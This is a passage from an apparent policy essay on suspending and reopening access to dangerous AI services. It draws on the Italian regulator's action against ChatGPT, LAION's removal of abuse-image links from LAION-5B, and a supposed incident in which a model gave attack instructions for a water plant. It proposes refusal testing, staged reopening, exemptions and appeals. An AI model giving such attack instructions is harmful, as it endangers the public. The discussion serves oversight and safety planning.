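The weakness was in the demands with deadlines after the service returned. OpenAI had until 15 May to run a public information campaign and until 30 September to introduce an age check stronger than asking users how old they were. The Garante later accused OpenAI of failing to carry out the campaign, and in November 2024 it imposed a €15 million fine for this and other alleged breaches. PPC Land reports that a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026 because responsibility for OpenAI had passed to the Irish regulator before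 the Garante's decision. ADVANT Nctm's *WHY DID THE COURT OF ROME ANNUL THE DATA PROTECTION AUTHORITY’S ORDER* (2026) confirms that the court did not examine the alleged breaches.

Once a service is open again, whoever closed it has much less leverage. One remedy is to reopen it for a fixed period, say 60 days, and extend that period only if the company has met the later demands.

#### Cleaning and reissuing LAION-5B

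LAION-5B is a dataset that LAION, a German non-profit, published for training and studying AI systems. It contains more than five billion links to images on the web, with text describing them, but not the images themselves. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported that researchers had identified hundreds of known abuse images through the dataset. LAION withdrew it on 19 December, the day before the report's release, according to Fortune (2023).

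LAION (2024) explains how it repaired the dataset without looking at the images. Child-protection groups in Britain and Canada supplied hashes of known abuse images and their web addresses, and the Stanford researchers supplied more. LAION had calculated hashes for the dataset's images in early 2023 to guard against tampering. It compared the lists and removed 2,236 matching links, an unknown number of which no longer worked.

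Hashes can find only images that somebody has already identified, so LAION also removed about 65 million entries that an automatic filter rated as very probably unsafe and whose text looked suspicious. That is roughly 29,000 entries for every matched link, but only about 1.1 per cent of the dataset. Such a wide safety margin did little harm here, but it often does more when it means cutting off customers.

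LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, just over eight months after the withdrawal. It gated the download and asked users for their affiliation.

People who already had the old dataset could repair it by comparing it with the new one and deleting everything LAION had removed. The deletions include millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which links led to abuse images. Offering this repair is more useful than asking people to delete their copies, because it leaves them with a working dataset. But LAION couldn't make anyone do it, and cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5.

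#### A test for a repaired model

A developer can set similar conditions for a dangerous model. In the water-plant incident, the developer might test the model with 1,000 new requests for attack instructions, written by people who did not work on the repair. If engineers reused the old requests, they might find only that the model had learned to refuse those.

Even if the repaired model refuses all 1,000 test requests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 1,000 malicious requests a day would produce about three dangerous answers. The developer could therefore reopen to 5 per cent of customers first, with a written limit on dangerous answers and an automatic shutdown if the limit is reached. Setting the limit beforehand matters because managers who have just announced a reopening will be reluctant to reverse it.

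### Exemptions

Defenders and hospitals that use a model to sort urgent messages both have a good claim to keep their access during a closure. A hospital needs a working model, so the previous version will often be enough. Defenders may need the dangerous ability itself, for instance to analyse an attack, as Hugging Face's responders had to.

One objection to exemptions is that they defeat the closure, because an attacker needs only one account that still works. Thieves will also have more reason to steal an exempted account once the others are closed. Tired staff may also grant exemptions to whoever complains most. The usual reply is that a closure without exemptions causes so much damage that somebody soon reverses it.

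Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gives 100 dangerous answers a day and repairs take ten days. A total closure stops all of them, but managers give in and reopen after three days, so it prevents 300. A closure with exemptions lets through ten a day but lasts the full ten days, so it prevents 900. The total closure would have to last nine days to prevent as many. If attackers got hold of exempted accounts and 70 dangerous answers a day got through, each closure would prevent 300.

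How long a total closure lasts seems to depend on who can end it. OpenAI could restore GPT-4o whenever it liked, and gave in within about a day. It could not end the restriction in Italy by itself, and that lasted four weeks, with no general exemption for essential users. Under the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, some vetted organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 14 days. LAION voluntarily kept its dataset offline for eight months, but people with old copies could continue working, and few people would have campaigned to restore links to abuse images. The reply is therefore strongest when a company has chosen to close a popular service.

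The case for exempting some customers from a suspension is weakest when a single answer from a model could be enough to cause a disaster. A developer might then suspend all access for the first night and readmit exempted customers the next morning, once staff have tested the models those customers use.

Exemptions are safer if the provider approves them before an emergency. Each should cover one task, require fresh login credentials and expire after a few days unless somebody renews it. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a commercial precedent in which large organisations and universities can turn on some older models for a limited transition period. This access is meant for convenience, so a customer running an essential service would need a firmer promise.

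### Notices, appeals and evidence

A closure notice should go to the software's owner and also appear in the error message the software receives. The message can include the time of the closure, a safe replacement, instructions for appealing and the time of the next update. It should leave out details that would help someone repeat the attack.

People who discover a danger also need to warn whoever can cut off access. LAION complained that it learned of the Stanford findings from journalists one day before publication, although the researchers had known about the links for weeks or months. The researchers had reported the original images to the police, but LAION could have withdrawn the dataset earlier if it had known.

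Customers may appeal because the provider has mistaken them for somebody else, or because the closure is doing them serious harm. Staff can check a mistaken identity from account records, as they do after a wrongful ban. Claims of serious harm need a quick decision about an exemption, so a hospital's appeal should be heard before those from people who have only lost access to a chatbot. Someone other than the person who ordered the closure should decide these appeals, since few people are good at spotting their own mistakes.

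Before changing anything, staff should save the logs, the faulty model and a sample of ordinary traffic. Without these, they can't later measure the closure's effect or test the repair against the original fault. Sometimes the law requires deletion instead. LAION (2023) noted, after talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that it had to delete the abuse-related data immediately. Hashes it had calculated months earlier let it identify the offending entries afterwards without keeping or viewing the images.

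### Rehearsals

A useful rehearsal of a closure would start at night, without warning, and use a harmless model that the developer has placed on every channel. Staff would close access to the model, phone the resellers, handle a few invented appeals and then reopen access, recording how long each step took.

To find out which customers depend on the real service, the provider could announce a ten-minute interruption on a quiet afternoon and see whose software fails. If Runway had done the same with its Hugging Face page, it would have learned about the missing settings while it could still restore them.
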